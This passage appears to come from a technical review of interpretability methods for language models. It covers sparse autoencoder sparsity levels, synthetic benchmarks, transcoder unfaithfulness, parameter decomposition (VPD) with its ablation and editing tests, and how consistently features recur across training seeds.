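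Too high an L0 causes a different problem, because spare latents allow several mixed directions to combine into the right activation. Sparsity then no longer rules out the alternatives, much as a perfect fit alone can't rule out rotations. This problem was easier to undo than too low an L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still learned the true features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents remained wrong because training failed to reach the correct solution, even though that solution was now both allowed and better.

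The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how similar the latents' directions are on average, because in the synthetic tests this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best near 200. If the true L0 is near 200, the many public SAEs with an L0 below 100 use too few active latents. The estimate is rough, because some of the curves are flat over a wide range. At L0 = 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit all latents.

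### Synthetic benchmarks

The tests above used few features and more dimensions than features. Larger tests published in 2026 used far more features than dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave four kinds of SAE the right number of latents and the right L0. When all features were equally common, three kinds recovered almost none of them, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps exactly 20 latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

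The spark theorem implies that a code with up to 50 of these random directions is the unique sparsest exact code, so the true code was almost always the sparsest one. TopK's success shows that an SAE with a simple encoder can learn the dictionary, which suggests that training is the main problem for the other three methods. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit gives training fewer alternatives to settle on. Confirming this explanation would require knowing the loss of the true features under each method.

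In a more realistic version, some features were about 20,000 times as common as others. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other kinds recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Here the objective is at least partly responsible for the low recovery, because missing a very rare feature hardly changes the average error.

Features in text are also correlated and hierarchical. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes both properties in a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at once. Two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because researchers assume language models also have more features than any SAE has latents.

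Matryoshka SAEs were the best SAEs at detecting individual features, with an F1 of about 0.88, but linear probes reached 0.974. The form of the SAE's encoder can't explain the gap, because it compares a weighted sum with a threshold, much as a probe does. However, the probes had labels, and the SAEs had only a quarter of the latents they would need to represent every feature separately. The benchmark therefore partly measures how well an SAE performs with too few latents.

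It also shows that a more powerful encoder can be worse at recovering the true features. SAEs that choose their latents by matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved these SAEs' reconstruction and made their feature recovery even worse. Nelson and colleagues had found that matching pursuit made synthetic codes much more consistent, but they applied it to dictionaries that other encoders had learned, with as many latents as there were true directions. With too few latents, a flexible encoder can apparently exploit accidental overlap between features.

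Tests on language models can't easily replace synthetic tests. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baselines in which they fixed the encoder or decoder at random values, or kept the decoder close to those values.

| Measure on language models | Trained SAEs | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification using a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
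| Editing facts through latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an SAE has found the model's features. The baselines were not completely random, though. One allowed each direction to turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six evaluations from SAEBench, the usual benchmark suite, and advises against using two of them, in part because their scores can get worse the longer an SAE trains. Among similar SAEs, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished one variant from another. The audit didn't cover the absorption measure.

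### A transcoder that memorises

A transcoder can also fail by giving the right output through a different computation than the network does. Chris Olah of Anthropic built a small example of this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), which he describes as preliminary.

The layer to be explained computes the absolute value of each input with two neurons,

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

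and treats every input separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these same parts. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. The true computation needs three active latents for p, one for each non-zero entry. The transcoder learned a new latent that responded to p as a whole and produced the entire answer, and it turned the three ordinary latents so that they stayed off there. This reduced the number of active latents on p from three to one, although the original layer has no special treatment of p.

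The difference matters when the input changes slightly. Suppose the new latent computes

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2).$$

At p, this gives the correct output, 1 in each of the first three places. If x₃ drops to 0.9, the true output is (1, 1, 0.9), but this latent alone gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The latent wrongly makes each output depend on all three inputs.

Olah found that such latents appeared when the product of the amount of repetition in the data and the strength of the sparsity penalty was large enough, so more of one could make up for less of the other. As with absorption, the objective rewards learning these incorrect latents.

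His proposed fix also compares slopes. The *Jacobian* J of a layer lists how strongly each output responds to each input. The fix adds a penalty on

$$\|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Computing this in full would be very expensive, but comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond in random directions gives the same result on average. In the toy example, the penalty removed the memorising latent, although the ordinary latents were still slightly off. Olah doesn't think that transcoders of real models should match the slopes perfectly, because superposition adds small responses that belong to no feature. A transcoder might also cheat by adding latents with large weights that are barely active, which changes its slopes at little cost.

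Cross-layer transcoders have a further incentive to skip intermediate steps. Suppose one layer computes B from A and the next computes C from B. A faithful description needs a latent for each step, but in a cross-layer transcoder a single latent that reads A can write both B and C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small Boolean network with known steps, where the transcoders could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs.

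### The greater-than circuit

Few computations in language models are understood well enough to check a sparse dictionary against. One candidate is how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this to MLP neurons that make years before the starting year less likely and later years more likely. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) examined the circuit with ordinary transcoders, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* later tested cross-layer transcoders on it.

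Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents and an L0 of 79. For the sentence above, the researchers picked the latents that most influenced the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year and recorded which answers each latent favoured.

Several of the strongest latents favoured larger numbers, and the text that activated them most strongly often involved increasing numbers. But the latents matched the known neurons only loosely. One favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for 11. One influential latent promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Others had no clear counterpart in the known circuit, such as a latent that favoured even numbers after odd ones and also responded to phrases like "pros and cons".

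Goodfire remarks that the narrow latents look more like special-case lookups than the original neurons do. These latents resemble Olah's memorising latent, since a sparsity penalty favours one latent for 11 over several general ones. The evidence is weak, partly because Goodfire selected the latents on a single sentence containing the year 1711, which makes latents for 11 more likely to appear. Many latents also affected the answers in ways that didn't match the examples that activated them, and nobody knows why.

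The "right answer" is uncertain here because the known circuit for choosing a later year failed all of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests. If the transcoder differs from that circuit, either description could be wrong.

### What imperfect dictionaries are good for

Bussmann and colleagues see their results as a good sign for SAEs, since a simple change in training reduced failures that had seemed fundamental. The fall in absorption from 20% to 6% supports their view. It also means that sparsity alone wasn't the right objective, because the methods that work add a further requirement.

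*SynthSAEBench* similarly attributes the SAEs' failures to their architecture and training. Its features are straight directions by construction, so the failures can't come from features that have some other shape. SAEs could therefore improve on the benchmark, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that they work on language models, whose features may not all be straight directions. The benchmark also relies on guesses about how many features there are and how strongly they correlate.

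Olah argues that SAEs should be judged more leniently than transcoders. An SAE only has to describe what the activations contain, and many dictionaries can do this without misleading anyone. Absorption weakens this argument, because someone who reads a latent as "starts with S" will wrongly conclude that the information is missing at "short". Having to reproduce the true output after a single layer also limits a transcoder's freedom to use a different method from the model's. Olah compares this to two sorting programs whose memory contents must match after every step. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, since their latents can skip steps.

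How much these errors matter depends on the use. The first-letter latents in very sparse SAEs had high precision but low recall, so they were usually right when active but missed many cases. That is good enough for finding examples of a concept or suggesting what a model might be computing, but not for a monitor that has to catch every case of deceptive behaviour. A probe is better for monitoring if researchers have labelled examples, though it can only find what they already thought to label. Goodfire's transcoder revealed the latent for even numbers without anyone looking for it, and without the laborious experiments behind the original circuit. Such findings are useful hypotheses that researchers can test on the model itself.

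## Removing parts of a decomposed language model

Nobody knows the right decomposition of a real language model, so researchers test a proposed one by removing parts and checking whether the model's predictions change as the decomposition implies. Bushnaq and colleagues produced the first parameter decomposition of a whole language model, using VPD, which trains its parts to withstand random and deliberately harmful removals. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters and was trained on The Pile, a large collection of text and code. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the word embeddings.

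VPD used 9,972 of its 38,912 available subcomponents. On average, 205 were active at each position, with 92 of them in the last layer and only 19 in the second. That is few for matrices of this size. Each matrix can have a rank of up to 768, so SVD could return as many as 18,432 rank-one parts across all the matrices. The second layer's query matrix, which helps determine where attention goes, has only 15 subcomponents in use.

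### How much the active parts reproduce

The usual score for a language model is its *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The original model's loss is 2.71, the same as if it guessed among e^2.71 ≈ 15 equally likely tokens each time. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss again with different subcomponents switched on, always leaving out the remainder Δ.

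| What is switched on | Loss | Equally likely tokens | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82.4% |
| Random masks (unimportant parts at random strength) | 2.84 | 17.1 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 19.1 | 11.3% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 19.9 | 9.4% |
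| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 20.5 | 8.0% |

A model's loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly towards the end. *Pretraining compute recovered* is the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached a given loss. The original model trained for 100,000 steps and reached a loss of 2.94 after about 11,800, or 11.8% of its training. The remaining 88,200 steps lowered the loss by only 0.23. The percentage may be too high, because Bushnaq and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over the whole run, and a shorter run with its own schedule would probably have reached 2.94 sooner.

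Most of the missing performance is lost by switching off the parts that the decomposition marks as unimportant. Switching them all on lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.72, and adding Δ lowers it by only another 0.01. Random masks give a loss between 2.72 and 2.94 because they leave the unimportant parts on at half strength on average.

The penalty on importance helps to explain this. The published training figures imply that each active subcomponent adds an average of about 0.001 per position to the training loss. If a subcomponent improves the reconstruction by less than that, marking it as important raises the total loss, so training tends to leave it inactive. Suppose the roughly 9,800 subcomponents used elsewhere but inactive at a given position would each improve the prediction by 0.00002. Each improvement would be too small to offset the penalty, but together they would improve it by about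 0.2. The 205 active subcomponents are therefore those whose benefit outweighs the penalty at one particular setting, and the model may also use many others slightly.

Other methods also lose much of the original model's performance. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10% of the pretraining compute when it replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4. VPD recovered 8–27% with every layer decomposed, but in a far smaller model. The comparison also assumes that both models used training compute about equally efficiently.

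### Searching for harmful removals

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the masks that do the most damage. They measured damage by the *KL divergence* between the original model's predictions and the masked model's, which is 0 if the two are identical. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score about 8.

| Steps in the search for harmful masks | Divergence |
|---|---|
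| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps of the search, the model still writes text that isn't complete nonsense, but after 160, its predictions are so confidently wrong that they are much worse than uniform guessing. This happens even though the search can only weaken or remove Δ and parts that the decomposition marks as at least partly unimportant.

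This may be harmless interference from superposed circuits, which a search can amplify by keeping only the disturbances that act in the same direction. Random masks do far less damage, with a divergence of about 0.24 when they apply to randomly selected matrices.

The other possibility is that the "unused" parts matter. Two results support this. First, the search had to use the same mask settings for all 128 texts in the batch, which makes it hard to exploit interference on individual texts. It could still adjust tens of thousands of values to fit one batch, so some of the damage may be specific to those texts. Second, the loss falls by 0.22 when all the unimportant parts are switched on, which random interference wouldn't explain. Applying masks found on one batch to new texts would help separate the two explanations, because a systematic flaw would cause damage there too.

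Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much more robustness is possible. They also propose replacing the nearly binary importances with a sliding scale, which would let a reader choose between a short, rough description and a longer, more accurate one. A sliding scale would fit the reconstruction results better than a sharp division into used and unused parts.

### Six parts or 150 for one prediction

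The difference between a small explanation and a robust one is easiest to see in the prediction of a single word. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest subcomponents that keep "her" likely, first without harmful masks and then with them.

| Search | Parts found | "her", only these parts on | "her", random masks | "her", harmful masks |
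|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without harmful masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With harmful masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun. The six parts also produce "her" after "The lady lost". They matter in the full model, where removing just one of them changes the top prediction to "his". But the explanation leaves out the parts that suppress other predictions, so it fails once the search can switch on rival parts selectively.

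The larger set, with 150 parts, doesn't fully explain the original model's prediction either. With only those parts on, the model gives "her" a probability of about 1, while the original model gives it 0.586. The search rewarded a high probability for the right word rather than agreement with the original model, so it could drop parts that lower that probability.

A small circuit can also be misleading about which parts matter. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547, and removing the second layer's attention-output subcomponents at the last position lowers this to 0.015. In the explanation found with harmful masks, removing the same subcomponents makes no difference when all the parts outside the explanation are off, so anyone who ran only this test would conclude that the attention layer is unnecessary. Under harmful masks, the same removal lowers the probability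 to 0.021, much as it does in the real model.

### Transcoders at equal sparsity

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring how much the loss increased. The transcoders used between 8 and 64 active latents per layer. The researchers used the three counts from the first section:

- Active parts per module, where VPD's modules are single matrices and a transcoder's module is a whole MLP layer.
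- Active parts per reconstructed MLP output, which counts both of VPD's matrices in each MLP layer and all the cross-layer latents that write to it.
- Total active parameters.

Of the three counts, the last is the least favorable to VPD in a comparison with per-layer transcoders. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840 parameters because it reads from 768 dimensions and writes to 3,072, or the reverse. A per-layer transcoder latent reads from and writes to 768 dimensions, so it has 1,536. A cross-layer latent in the first layer also has 3,840, since it writes to all four layers. VPD had a smaller increase in loss at equal sparsity under all three counts.

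None of the counts includes the mechanism that selects the active parts. To select them, a transcoder computes one weighted sum for each latent, whereas VPD uses a separate transformer about eight times the size of the language model.

The training objectives also differed. VPD learns to reproduce the model's final output, while transcoders usually learn to reproduce the output of each layer, including details that hardly affect the final prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the final output as well. A transcoder in a later layer could then take as input either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. A third option is to replace only one layer at a time.

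If a transcoder computed what its layer computes, this choice would make little difference. In fact it made an enormous one.

| How the per-layer transcoders trained | Increase in loss, same conditions | Increase in loss, other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with earlier errors |
| Reading activations with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with original activations |
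| One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four replaced |

An increase in loss of 2.9–3.5 nats is like going from guessing among 15 equally likely tokens to guessing among roughly 270–500. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Apparently the transcoders learned to imitate the MLP layers and also to work with each other's errors, or with the absence of errors.

VPD's loss increased by 0.32–0.42 under all three conditions. It no longer outperformed the transcoders under every condition, since the best transcoders did better under the conditions they were trained for. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as an expected trade-off for faithfulness. VPD's stability across conditions is good evidence against one kind of cheating, but it is partly a result of training. VPD masks a random selection of matrices at every training step, so it has already been trained with some layers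 intact and others damaged. A fairer comparison would use transcoders trained on a similar mixture, which might also be more stable.

### A behaviour spread over several heads

To count as mechanisms, the parts should also do something specific. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with *intruder detection*, in which a language model receives several texts that activate a part and must pick out the one that doesn't. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. This cutoff seems reasonable, because dropping the parts below it raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. But a high score shows only that the texts that activate a part have something in common, so finding out what the part does requires intervening on the model.

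Attention makes a good test because a behaviour can extend over several heads. In the second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several of the other five also attend to it. Decomposing the query and key matrices splits each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents. Apart from scaling and the remainder Δ, the score of head h for attending from position t to position s is

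$$\sum_{c,c'} (v_{Q,c}\cdot x_t)\,\Big[(u^{h}_{Q,c})^{\top} R_{t-s}\,u^{h}_{K,c'}\Big]\,(v_{K,c'}\cdot x_s).$$

The first and last factors measure how strongly the activations x at the two positions match the reading directions v of the query part c and the key part c′. The middle factor measures how well the two parts' writing directions u align in head h, and the rotation R makes this depend on the distance between the positions. Each part uses the same v for all heads but has a separate section of u for each head, so one pair can control attention in several heads at once.

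The layer uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, which form 720 pairs. The pair of query part 316 and key part 329 contributes most at short distances in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query part 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query part had no noticeable effect. Removing only this pair's contribution from the attention scores also destroyed the behaviour. VPD finds a single pair of parts where counting heads would give several previous-token heads.

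The heads still seem to do partly different work. They tend to read different information from the previous token, though the evidence for this is weak. Query part 316 isn't specific to the behaviour. It also pairs with a key part that responds to punctuation and line breaks, and together they direct attention to earlier ones.

Per-input minimality contributed little to isolating this pair. The query part is active at 96.7% of positions and the key part at 99.8%, so both are needed on almost every input. If the layer contained a second behaviour that was also used at nearly every position, the penalty on active parts would do little to separate the two behaviours.

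### Rewriting the emoticon part

A more demanding test is to change a part and predict what will happen. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one of them and replaced its writing direction u with the output direction for the letter "o":

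$$u\,v^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; -\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\,v^{\top}.$$

The minus sign is needed because this part's v·x is negative on emoticons, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edited model turned emoticons into surprised faces, ":o", without further training.

To measure side effects, the researchers compared the edited and original models' predictions on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on other tokens throughout the dataset. They ran the same comparison for LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. With only 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but more across the dataset. With 947 examples, it had fewer in both places. The manual edit was the first technique they tried, but they also picked this task because the model had a few parts that dealt only with emoticons.

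Goodfire presents the edit as a demonstration that VPD finds real computational machinery. The edit does show that the part's reading direction picks out a specific situation well enough to attach a new response to it. But it gives little evidence of what the part originally did, because it overwrites the writing direction. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured success by the probability of "o" at positions where the part is active, so emoticons that don't activate the part aren't counted as failures.

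### Follow-up tests and larger models

A later paper, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), decomposes only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen inputs. On these inputs, the subcomponents have to work even when a search removes the remainder Δ. On all other text, Δ stays fully on, so it can hold every mechanism that the chosen inputs don't need.

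Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, and to two lines of Python that the model completes as "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Removing the parts specific to one line erased that completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. They then selected two pairs of parts in advance and swapped the writing directions within each pair, which made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Unlike the emoticon edit, the swap reuses the parts' existing writing directions, and training had not optimised for it. When they trained the decomposition on the two prompts alone, much as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* did with two sentences about athletes, removing the resulting parts also damaged predictions on unrelated text.

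The same approach works for larger subtasks. Vigouroux and Sharkey returned to the four-layer model and found 1,638 subcomponents for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. With only these subcomponents on, the model's predictions diverged from the original's by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language they tested. Removing individual subcomponents that specialise in CSS, such as one for indentation, worsened predictions for CSS but not for the other languages.

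These results support the view that the parts have specific functions, but Sharkey helped develop VPD, and memorised completions are easy to target. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that if a model can do a task in several ways, the method may find only one and leave the rest in Δ.

VPD did poorly in an independent test on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one matrix in each of three models and compared VPD with their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which ties each weight part to one feature of the activations. They used intruder detection, where chance is 0.20, and an editing test, which removed the parts most relevant to a chosen SAE latent and measured how much more this affected that latent than others. An editing score of 1 means the edit was no more precise than removing the same number of random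 parts.

| Model | Intruder score, VPD | Intruder score, ASPD | Editing score, VPD | Editing score, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's parts were at most barely more coherent than chance. Ignoring low importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, didn't change this. Cao and colleagues attribute the result to the training signal, which for each matrix comes only from the model's final output, many layers later. But when they also trained VPD to match the matrix's own output, its intruder scores rose only to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24, so the training signal can't be the whole explanation.

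Tuning may partly explain VPD's failure. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the importance penalty and learning rates usually need extensive adjustment for each new model. Cao and colleagues used the same penalty and learning rate for VPD on all three models, though they report that adjusting the penalty automatically didn't change their conclusions. The editing test also treats SAE latents as the right targets, which may favour a method built around such features. VPD's failure therefore doesn't prove that these models lack separable mechanisms, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on models of this size.

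ASPD scales better partly because its parts aren't required to add up to the weights, and its training doesn't check whether the inactive parts can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues added these requirements to a related method, which mostly lowered its scores. In an ASPD decomposition of all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small, removing one query part and one key part largely suppressed the attention of a head that Wang and colleagues had identified in the indirect-object circuit. This shows that the two parts matter to this head, but not that the parts ASPD leaves inactive are unnecessary.

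## Whether the same parts come back with another seed or dictionary size

If sparsity singles out the parts that a network uses, two searches that differ only in their random starting point (the *seed*) should find the same parts. A search with room for more parts than the network contains should also find them. Researchers can check both predictions without knowing which parts the network uses.

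Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the parts are right. Treating the whole network as one part gives the same answer every time. An SAE can absorb "starts with S" into its latent for "short" because doing so lowers the training loss, so other runs will tend to make the same mistake. Runs can also agree because they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection used the same seed, which may partly explain earlier matches between its SAEs for neighbouring layers.

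Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that the parts are wrong. When several circuits can each produce a behaviour, different searches may find different ones. For example, a 2×2 identity matrix splits into two rank-one parts in infinitely many equally good ways. A run can also get stuck in a poor solution, which is a problem with the optimiser, not the network.

### Feature splitting and canonical units

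When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE it became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

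Splitting would matter less if it stopped at some dictionary size and left a final list of features. Leask and colleagues call such a list *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature on it breaks down into smaller ones). They looked for a canonical list mainly in eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues "stitched" latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. If an added latent lowers the smaller SAE's error, it supplies missing information. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added latent duplicates it. There were too many combinations to try, so for GPT-2 they treated a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with the SAE half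 its size.

One of the new latents responded to "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE's error differed less, at 2.52 and 2.23. So the smaller SAE's error came partly from missing something, not only from describing the same things more coarsely.

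Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, the reverse of splitting. Sparsity favours such combinations, as it favoured the extra latent for "red and square".

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are atomic by training a second SAE, which they call a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each latent's direction using about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

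Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions of the large SAE's latents. The best four of 2,304 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would explain only about 5%, so those latents clearly share structure. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

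But the meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, and some of that may distinguish Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity limit, so its latents may be no more atomic than those it decomposes. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task.

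### Giving VPD more room

The any-combination ablation test should make parameter decomposition resist splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by decomposing their 67-million-parameter model again with half, twice and four times the original number of available subcomponents, a range of about 19,500 to 156,000. The number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. By contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them at both sizes.

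Some of this contrast may come from the training methods. TopK dictionaries usually train with an extra loss term that brings unused latents into use, which would help fill a dictionary of any size. Still, VPD used less than a twentieth of the parts it had room for.

The number of parts could stay constant while the parts themselves change, so Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the directions that parts write to. They counted two parts as a match if the cosine between their directions was above 0.5. For per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of the parts in a small decomposition had more than one match in a large one, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

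The transcoder figure is good evidence of splitting. The VPD figure is harder to interpret because a part with no match also counts as not split. Between two VPD runs with different seeds, the average cosine between a part's writing direction and its closest counterpart is 0.48, just below the threshold. Many parts of the small decomposition may therefore have had no match in the large one. The share of parts with exactly one match would show whether this happened.

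### SAEs with different seeds

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs requires first matching their latents. Paulo and Belrose chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They called a latent *shared* if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, but random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close.

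Two SAEs trained from different seeds on an MLP layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each and the same data in the same order, shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more runs increased the share of matched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many runs were added.

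Latents without a partner were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent assigned to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to single characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would probably never have found the first latent.

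Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. They compared only writing directions and let several latents share a partner, which makes matching easier. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. Training longer reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

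The unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, and removing four times as many of them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Their automatic explanations were mostly about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

The effect of dictionary size varied. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents in one layer of Pythia-160M rose from 6% to 47% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, but in GPT-2 it fell from 8% to 5% over the same range.

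### Same subspace, different directions

Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that runs often find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. They built synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. In another instance of the rotation problem, the runs found fairly similar planes, but latents for the 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

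The unstable latents of GPT-2 also seem to occupy a subspace that recurs from run to run. This subspace is large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, compared with about 620 for stable latents. Two runs can agree on a subspace that large without having much in common. The researchers say their explanation may not cover every unstable latent.

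If it is right in many cases, the remedy is to report the subspace as one part with several dimensions, because a list of single directions would suggest more detail than the data support. Parameter decomposition similarly groups rank-one pieces that act together.

### Methods that give more consistent dictionaries

Some kinds of SAE recover the same latents much more consistently than others when retrained. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

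| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |

The L1 penalty gives by far the most consistent latents and the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs. This consistency doesn't make L1 latents more accurate, because the L1 penalty is also the one that provably rewards absorption. In both studies, TopK SAEs were more consistent when allowed fewer active latents, but too low a limit makes SAEs mix correlated features.

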